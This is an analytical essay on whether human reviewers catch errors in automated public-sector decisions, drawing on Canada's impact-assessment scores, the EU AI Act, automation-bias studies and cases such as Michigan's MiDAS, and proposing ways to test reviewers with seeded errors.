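The scores below are invented. The first two columns assume that the office buys its software from a company. The third assumes that the office writes a few simple rules of its own, such as "stop payment if a second income appears in the tax register", and applies them to data it already holds.

| Part of the questionnaire (maximum) | Granting a routine claim | Cutting off a household, bought system | Cutting off a household, simple rules |
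|---|---|---|---|
| Project (22) | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| System (17) | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Algorithm (15) | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Type of decision (8) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact (52) | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Data (55) | 22 | 34 | 20 |
| **Total (169)** | **58 (34%)** | **110 (65%)** | **79 (47%)** |
| **Level** | **II** | **III** | **II** |

In the first two columns, the directive gives a sensible answer. Once an expert has reviewed the system, it may grant routine claims by itself, but a person must decide whether to cut a household off.

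The third column is more troubling because the machine may now decide alone, although the household loses the same money and faces the same eviction. The questions on impact carry only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the questions on data. A decision could score the maximum for impact and type, 60 points or 36 percent, and stay in Level II unless the other questions added about 26 more. The total largely measures how complicated the software is. Complicated software deserves more scrutiny, but a simple rule can harm a family just as badly, for example if the second income in the register belongs to someone with the same name.

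The deduction for mitigation can have a similar effect. A system with 98 risk points, or 58 percent, is at Level III. If the office earns enough mitigation points for consulting widely, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy, the system's score falls to about 83 points, or 49 percent, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. These precautions are worth taking, but they don't make an eviction easier to reverse.

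The directive also assigns one level to a whole project, so if the office bought a single system to grant claims and cut households off, both functions would share a score. The office would do better to treat them as two projects and assess each separately. It should also make sure that the first system only grants claims and passes any it can't grant to a caseworker. The lower score would then be fair. If the system also refused routine claims, the office would have to score it for the harm those refusals do.

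The AI Act would put both decisions in the same class, because it lists granting and revoking benefits together. A machine could make either, subject to the high-risk duties once they apply, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still require a person's involvement or a law authorising the automation. If the office used the fraud system to cut households off only because they resembled past fraudsters, and benefit fraud is a crime in that country, it could be making the kind of prediction that Article 5 of the AI Act forbids. The rule in the third column wouldn't raise that problem, because it relies on a recorded fact about the household. The Act probably wouldn't cover that rule, because it excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

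### How lists and criteria fail

An organisation can check whether a list covers its use of automation without much argument, but the list includes only uses that its drafters thought of and had the votes to include. The ICO gives the example of an insurer that sets drivers' premiums from their social media posts. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance but doesn't mention car insurance, so this insurer could fall outside the list, while one that priced health cover the same way would fall within it. The effect on the customer doesn't explain the difference when a driver needs her car to get to work.

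Lists of banned and high-risk uses also go out of date. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the bans and Annex III need revising, and its *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* deals with that question. The Commission can add high-risk uses within Annex III's eight areas by itself, but adding an area or a ban requires new legislation. Companies can change their software faster than the EU can revise the lists, and could turn a chatbot that drafts letters into one that recommends refusals in a single afternoon.

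General criteria, such as how serious and how reversible the effects are, can cover uses that nobody foresaw. The Canadian questionnaire would apply to a new kind of federal decision as soon as a department proposed it. But criteria also need updating. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that Canadian officials have repeatedly revised the questions and scoring, and call the assessment a work in progress.

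The greater danger with criteria is that the organisation applying them wants a particular answer. A Canadian department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a low score saves it money and time. It can get one without lying, because whether a wrongful refusal has a "moderate" or a "high" effect on someone's economic interests is a matter of opinion, and the official deciding has probably never missed a rent payment. The problem is made worse by the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the department doesn't know an answer. A department that has never asked what happens to the households it cuts off would therefore get a lower score than one that asked and found evictions.

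Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares algorithmic impact assessments with those used for the environment, human rights and privacy, warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". To guard against this, Canada requires expert review and publishes the answers so that anyone can read them and object. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the country's public register of AI systems, points out that a system's behaviour also depends on office workflows, which often stay undocumented. A form may state that an officer makes the decision but omit that she follows the system every time.

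Expert review starts only at Level II, so a department that scores its system at Level I avoids review by the people most likely to notice if the score is too low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, assigns Level I and 30 risk points to a system that helps staff prioritise active employment insurance claims. Under the rules at the time, the system needed no expert review or notice to claimants, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement. The score may well be right, because sorting a queue does less harm than refusing a claim. But someone whose claim is repeatedly placed at the back of the queue waits longer for money, and no outside expert had to consider how often that happens.

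The AI Act has a similar problem. Article 6(3) takes a system off the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task, and the provider makes that judgment first. The provider must document its reasons, and a system that profiles people always stays on the list. The EU's list therefore depends partly on a criterion that providers can interpret generously, though within tighter limits than Canada's.

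The Platform Work Directive combines the two methods better. It lists foreseeable decisions, such as suspending an account, and uses a criterion only to add others that do equivalent harm. Canada could similarly require a person for every decision that cuts off a household's income, whatever its score, and use the questionnaire to find other decisions that should require one. It could also reverse the instruction on unknown answers and give them the highest score, so that the benefits office would have a reason to find out what happened to the families it cut off.

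## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Canada's directive reserves the most serious decisions for people, and Article 22 and SB 947 also rely on a person reviewing the machine's output. Under all three, part of that person's role is to notice when the machine is wrong. Studies in laboratories, hospitals and job centres have found that reviewers often miss errors, though some do much better than others.

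### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Reviewing yes-or-no decisions reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This means *d* × *e* must be greater than *w* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of its right decisions that they reverse.

Say the invented benefits office has reviewers with a *d* of 40 percent and a *w* of 5 percent. They correct 2,000 of the system's 5,000 errors but also reverse 4,750 of its 95,000 right decisions, which leaves 7,750 errors instead of 5,000. If they correct only 40 percent of the errors, they would have to leave about 98 percent of the right decisions alone, rather than 95 percent, to reduce the total number of errors.

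The office needs to know which kinds of mistakes its reviewers make as well as how many, because some may do more harm than others. Suppose the 5,000 errors are split evenly between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, and a wrongful refusal does five units of harm while a wrongful payment does one. Suppose also that the reviewers correct 2,000 wrongful refusals and no wrongful payments, and that all 4,750 of their own mistakes are payments to people whom the system had rightly refused. The total harm falls from 15,000 units to 9,750, although the number of errors rises by more than half. If the reviewers had instead refused 4,750 people whom the system had rightly paid, those mistakes alone would have added 23,750 units.

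### Experiments before 2025

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI in diagnosis. Some of the clearest numbers come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

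The first two columns of figures below are the published results. The other two follow from them.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong (*d*) | Wrong despite a right suggestion (*w*) | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 71% |

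The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70 percent. The two less experienced groups did worse than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and the very experienced radiologists did about one percentage point better. This small gain depended on the suggestions being wrong so often. If only 5 percent of them had been wrong and the very experienced radiologists had kept the same *d* and *w*, they would have been right about 80 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the suggestions.

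The radiologists might have deferred more to a better system, and two good radiologists can disagree about a BI-RADS grade. The experiment also had no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how well they would have done alone. But even the best group missed more than half of the machine's mistakes, which makes it hard to believe that expertise alone protects people from them.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The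 loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as a benefits decision does.

A software company can correctly quote the first figure, and a critic of human review the second, because the figures are relevant to different decisions. The first is relevant to whether to give caseworkers a tool, and the second to whether to keep both the caseworkers and the tool when one of them would do better alone.

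People and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same interface for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
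| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time and people working with it were wrong 10 percent of the time, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. In the hotel task, people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust their own judgment if they are good at the task, but not if they are bad at it. This explanation fits their data, but they didn't test it.

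If the average is right, it supports Green's objection to having staff check a system that predicts better than they do. But the pooled experiments varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any one office. They also excluded tasks that neither people nor machines could do alone.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average. Doctors also gained little from access to a model more capable than they were, in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76 percent and those who didn't scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Nobody knows whether the doctors asked it the wrong questions or dismissed its right answers. Current models are considerably more capable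 than GPT-4, but the trial shows that people don't automatically become as accurate as the model they use.

### Hiring and lending professionals

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on this in the summer of 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

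The researchers first had 528 members of the public complete a timed addition task and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would work or how much they would repay. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version excluded gender and nationality.

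Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair AI's grades and a third had the generic AI's. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They didn't follow either closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's news article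 *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were "just as likely to follow" advice from either AI, which readers could mistake for a finding that overseers usually followed the advice.

Yet even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without the AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians. So the professionals ignored much of the AI's useful information but still adopted its bias. In terms of the formula, a reviewer can have both a low *d* and a high *w*, and telling her to be more sceptical may only raise both.

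The stakes were only a few euros, and the choices were simpler than in real hiring. But the participants did this work for a living, and more than half often used decision-support software. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

### Newer experiments

Some newer studies with better designs have confirmed the older findings. In the 2025 experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once without AI and once with AI markings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers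 stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography study, although each group was tiny.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also looked at the images less closely, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the size of the drop may differ in practice. But unlike the 2023 mammography study, this one compared the same readers with and without AI, and it suggests that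 the AI made them worse at catching the cancers it missed.

This implies that if an office has a person check only the cases a system flags, reviewers are likely to be less careful about the rest.

Training may not solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a language model's suggestions on six cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers planted serious mistakes in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who got unaltered suggestions. An employer therefore can't assume that 20 hours of training will protect its reviewers from a machine's mistakes. Because all 44 physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

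When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A caseworker who sees a colleague's provisional decision might therefore be as easily swayed as one who sees an automated score.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that most had given people little chance to learn. The typical participant did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. When people had both feedback and explanations, humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback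 they clearly did worse (*g* = −0.31).

This makes sense, because an explanation is only useful to someone who has learned which explanations to believe. But the first estimate's range of uncertainty includes a small loss, and none of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback. Berger and colleagues say that stronger conclusions need experiments that do. The finding is also less reassuring for a benefits office than for a laboratory, because a caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal will usually find out only if the claimant appeals and someone tells her the result.

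Large medical trials have shown that people working with AI can outperform people working without it. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the reduced reading doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers. The trial is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI, but it doesn't show that they caught the AI's mistakes, because no group had the AI read alone.

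One result in favour of human involvement comes from hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software showed a recruiter a list of recommended candidates. The recruiter could consult the list and then search for more people, or ignore it and search a database of over 180,000 CVs by hand. The study measured how evenly men and women were represented among the selected candidates, taking qualifications into account. By this measure, recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI, and recruiters who consulted the recommendations before doing their own search produced the fairest.

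The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies. Fairness between men and women is also not the same as accuracy, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. The portal hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters probably weren't consciously correcting the AI's bias. Unlike the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, though, they could search for people the system had left out. Kaya and Bogers mention an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters gained from a weaker AI but did worse than novices with a stronger one, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Recruiters who still have to search for candidates themselves have less opportunity to stop paying attention.

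### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may become less able to catch errors after years of relying on an automated system. The main evidence so far is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. Doctors performing colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. In one randomized trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

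Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a relative drop of about a fifth.

Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI, and three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, which seems right. If the effect is real, though, it could turn a useful check into a harmful one. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers start with a *d* of 40 percent and a *w* of 2 percent. They correct 2,000 errors and add 1,900, a small improvement. If their *d* then falls by a fifth, to 32 percent, with no sign of the change on their screens,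 they correct only 1,600 errors and still add 1,900.

Colonoscopy differs from reviewing benefits claims, and a caseworker may retain her knowledge of the rules better than a doctor retains visual skill. But the doctors in the study still performed some procedures without AI, while a caseworker who sees a score on every claim gets no practice at assessing claims unaided.

### Polish job centres

Polish job centres provide a rare count of how often officials changed a machine's result in practice. From 2014, a scoring system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the score used 24 pieces of data, collected at registration and in a computer-based interview. About two thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which received the most help. Around 30 percent were placed in the third, for people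 with serious difficulties such as illness or addiction, and local offices offered them little. They were formally excluded from most employment programmes and could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

The clerk was therefore the main safeguard. The government intended the score as advice, and the software let clerks reject it. According to early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

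An excellent system would also produce few overrides, but few people in the job centres thought theirs was excellent. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local offices called the profiling useless for their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the result and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision to change it. The EDPS notes more generally that operators may hold back from overriding a system for fear that it will turn out to have been right.

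Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of results they changed. If the Polish system put 10 percent of people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed 1 percent of results corrected at most a tenth of its errors, or at most a twentieth if it misplaced 20 percent. The actual share would be lower, since some of their changes must have been mistakes.

The ceiling holds only if overriding the result was the clerks' sole way of influencing it, which may not be true. In the interview, clerks had to match a person's account of what was keeping them out of work to one of 22 set answers, so a sympathetic clerk could have steered the score without overriding it. In many areas the computer's result was effectively final, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation,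 professional norms and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human attention. The Polish figures support that criticism, because fear can keep a clerk from correcting an error they have noticed.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling in 2018 because the law itself should have specified which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

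### Michigan's fraud cases

In Michigan, human handling seems at first sight to have halved the errors in findings of benefit fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS made some findings alone and began other cases before referring them to an investigator. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of both kinds of finding, which covered those that nobody had appealed.

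| How the agency made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 percent error rate (Associated Press, 2017) comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 cases.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The computer had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud. An investigator can explore a claimant's intent by asking her about it, which may be one reason fewer of the investigators' cases were reversed.

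But 44 percent is a terrible result for a human safeguard. The wage data partly explain it. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals up to then. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her wages average $500 a week over the whole quarter, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. An investigator who checks the accusation against the same average will confirm it. Only the employer's weekly records, or the woman herself, would show that it is false.

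The gap between 85 and 44 percent in the Michigan data also doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught, because the review covered only fraud findings and left out flagged cases that investigators dropped. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags sent to investigators were false, the same rate as among the computer's own findings, and that the investigators upheld all 15 true ones. For 44 percent of their findings to be wrong, they must have upheld about 12 of the false flags and dropped the other 73, catching 86 percent of the errors. But if the agency sent them a different mix of cases, in which only 44 of every 100 flags were false, they could have upheld every flag, catching no errors, and produced the same figure.

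In the meantime, the findings affected the people accused. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

### What laboratories and workplaces can show

The Michigan puzzle is typical of field evidence. The reviewers have real workloads and supervisors, but somebody has decided which cases they see, and often nobody knows the right answers. Michigan is unusual because the state later worked out the right answers, at considerable expense. In an experiment, the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can assign people to conditions at random, so they can measure *d* and *w* and identify what caused a difference.

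Experiments leave out much of what matters at work. In the 2023 mammography study, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and a radiologist who followed one harmed no patient. Real systems usually err less often, which could make reviewers even less alert, so experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. But participants in experiments also cannot telephone a claimant, ask a colleague or order another test, so the results may instead understate it. Nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger in a particular office.

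Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" should have evidence of what the human achieves. They plan to survey practitioners about how often practitioners override AI and to observe them at work. Such surveys would be useful because Poland's count is one of very few. But an override rate alone doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones. A reviewer who overrides 5 percent of a system's decisions could be correcting all of its errors or none of them. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch also requires establishing the right decision in at least a sample of cases.

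### When people add something

People review best when they have knowledge the system lacks. The participants in Cabrera's bird task recognised many birds that the AI got wrong, and the Danish recruiters could search beyond the software's list. A Michigan investigator could have asked for weekly pay records. A reviewer who only rereads the data behind the score has no such advantage, and if the system interprets those data better than she does, she will probably make the results worse.

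Reviewers also seem to do better when they can check an output without redoing the whole task. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has improved cancer screening more than open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at a highlighted spot and judge it herself, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, and the eye-tracking study shows its limit, since the AI highlights nothing for the doctor to check when it misses a cancer. For a benefits office, the hypothesis would favour outputs such as "these two income figures conflict" over a bare score of 0.1.

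Which claims the office's reviewers check may matter as much as how well they check them. Of its 100,000 claims, 90,000 are routine and 10,000 are hardship claims. The system makes 1,800 errors on the routine claims and 3,200 on the hardship claims. Suppose again that reviewers correct 40 percent of the errors they review (*d*) and wrongly change 5 percent of the correct decisions (*w*), for both kinds of claim. On routine claims they correct 720 errors and add 4,410. On hardship claims, where the system errs far more often, they correct 1,280 and add 340. Checking everything therefore raises the total from 5,000 errors to 7,750, while checking only the hardship claims lowers it to 4,060. Checking only hardship claims would also give reviewers ten times as long for each file, enough to telephone some of the families.

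## What makes a human check real

Even with an hour for each hardship claim, the office's reviewers may not stop wrongful refusals. A caseworker might spot one but correct it only after the letter has gone out. Or she might let it stand because her manager judges her by how many files she closes.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they set out four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably: causal power (some action open to her would avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows enough to choose that action), self-control (she is in a state to carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to carry it out).

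### How each condition can fail

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the result. A benefits office might give a reviewer an override button but send the day's payments to the bank at noon, even though her corrections don't reach the system until six. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option". In 2020 the UK exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

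Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case, the system and the possible remedies. The caseworker lacks it if her screen shows a monthly income and a score of 0.1 but no payslips. Explaining the score to her may not help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

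Self-control includes being able to stay attentive. By her 300th claim of the day, the caseworker may be clicking without reading. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, reportedly while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to keep her watching. Sterz and colleagues would agree about the design, since they consider oversight ineffective if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

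A caseworker has fitting intentions if she is trying to prevent harm while giving other interests suitable weight. A bonus for closing files works against this. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many approved them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Sterz and colleagues find the other three conditions reflected in the AI Act's articles on oversight, but almost nothing about intentions.

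Their account also helps decide who deserves blame. Someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what she lets through. A caseworker with 72 seconds for each claim is not the one to blame under this test or Green's.

Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the job. A person who meets their conditions is able and willing to reduce harm, but the conditions don't establish how much harm she prevents. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much rarer or less severe it makes harm, which an office can find out only by measuring.

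### The European checklist

The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns much of this into practical arrangements. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, though the EDPS did not design it as a formal compliance test.

| What the office would arrange | Condition it mainly serves | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during review | Self-control | Partly tested: people catch less as requests pile up |
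| Authority to halt the whole system without reprisal | Causal power | Expert judgement, informed by failures such as Poland's |
| Two independent reviewers for high-stakes decisions | Epistemic access | Expert judgement |
| Training that uses known failures of the system | Epistemic access | Tested, with mixed results |
| Regular tests of caseworkers without the machine | Epistemic access | Expert judgement; the colonoscopy study suggests a need |
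| Seeded errors | Self-control | Airports use them; expert judgement elsewhere |
| Checks on a sample of decision logs, for example 10 percent | None directly; shows whether the rest works | Expert judgement and basic statistics |

A reviewer needs authority to halt the system because overriding one decision leaves the cause of the error in place. When a caseworker sees a third strange refusal of a weekly-paid claimant, she should be able to hold all such refusals until somebody investigates. Holding them may make the office miss its targets that day, so she needs to know she won't be penalized for it.

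For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with an agreed way to settle disagreements. If two reviewers each notice 40 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will notice 64 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and a third person can decide whenever they differ. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved and just agrees, the figure stays at 40 percent. The EDPS accepts reviews done one after the other where there is time for reflection, but a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer is more likely to catch an error the first one missed. Even then, both will often miss the same errors, for instance because they are looking at the same wrong wage figure, so 64 percent is optimistic.

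Having caseworkers decide some settled claims with the score hidden helps to preserve their skills. The office also learns how often they err on their own and whether it makes sense to have them correct the system at all. Delaying the score can help with live claims too. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for themselves before they decide seems to partly counter their tendency to follow the machine's answer, although they then like the system less.

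The EDPS also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and nobody should deploy it until its makers have dealt with the risks. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", but a system that gets 32 percent of hardship claims wrong surely needs frequent intervention. Even with reviewers who reduced those errors, more than a fifth of the claims could easily still be wrong.

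This warning is a problem for anyone who relies on review, because reviewers help most where the system errs most, and the office shouldn't be using the system there. The office should therefore leave the hardship claims to caseworkers, as Green's scheme would also require. The warning needn't count against a system that passes unclear cases to a person before deciding them, since deferring a case isn't an error.

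### What proper review costs in staff

A workload limit is useful only if the office knows how long a real check takes. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, illness and training. The number of staff the office needs is then:

claims × minutes per claim ÷ 60 ÷ 1,600

Reviewing 100,000 claims at 5 minutes each takes 8,333 hours, which requires about 5 full-time staff. At 20 minutes each, it requires about 21. An office that planned for 20-minute reviews but assumed that staff would review for eight hours on all 250 working days would hire only 17 and fall behind. The limit per reviewer for an eight-hour shift would be 96 claims at 5 minutes each or 24 at 20 minutes each.

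If the office can afford only five people, it could instead have two caseworkers independently review each of the 10,000 hardship claims. At 20 minutes per caseworker, this would take 6,667 hours. Checking the logs of a tenth of the 90,000 routine claims, at 5 minutes per claim, would take another 750 hours. Together, these reviews would require 4.6 staff, fewer than a quick look at every claim would.

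Reviewing a sample of logs leaves most routine claimants without an individual check, and the EDPS points out that log reviews come after the decision has taken effect. A sample can also miss a rare fault entirely. If a fault affects ten people a year, a random tenth of the logs will include none of them about 35 percent of the time. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

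Reviewers may also prefer to check selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The study's four workshops can't show that selective checking catches more errors, but frustration matters in practice if it makes reviewers stop trying.

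### Testing reviewers with known errors

An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by placing known errors among their real cases. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that unpredictably inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regular tests of this kind, as long as they don't harm reviewers' performance or affect real people.

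The benefits office could test its reviewers by taking old claims whose right answer is settled, attaching the wrong outcome and putting them in the queue. A block would stop any letter or payment from going out. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 such errors, their estimated catch rate would be 40 percent. The standard error, which measures how much that estimate varies by chance, would be √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it would run from roughly 30 to 50 percent.

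The office would need about 400 seeded errors to halve that range. For a single reviewer who catches 8 of 20, the range is about 20 to 60 percent, which is far too wide for ranking or disciplining her.

These ranges allow only for chance, and the estimate can also be wrong if the seeded errors are unlike the real ones. Nearly every reviewer will notice an obvious error, such as a claimant's birth year entered as 1870. Test cases taken from successful appeals will contain the kind of error that claimants can recognise. A good test would also include claims that look right on the screen and can be found wrong only by checking the weekly payslips, as in Michigan's false fraud findings. It would include settled claims with the right outcome too, because seeded errors can't show how often reviewers change a right decision to a wrong one.

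Reviewers should learn their results soon afterwards, since feedback seems to help people use a machine's advice well.

### Why the override rate misleads

The share of the system's decisions that reviewers override is a flawed measure of oversight, though many offices will be tempted to use it because they already have the figure. Four hypothetical offices, each with 100,000 decisions, illustrate the problem.

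| Office | System's errors | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 2% | 800 |
| B | 10,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 2% | 9,000 |
| C | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,750 | 6.75% | 7,750 |
| D | 10,000 | 6,000 | 750 | 6.75% | 4,750 |

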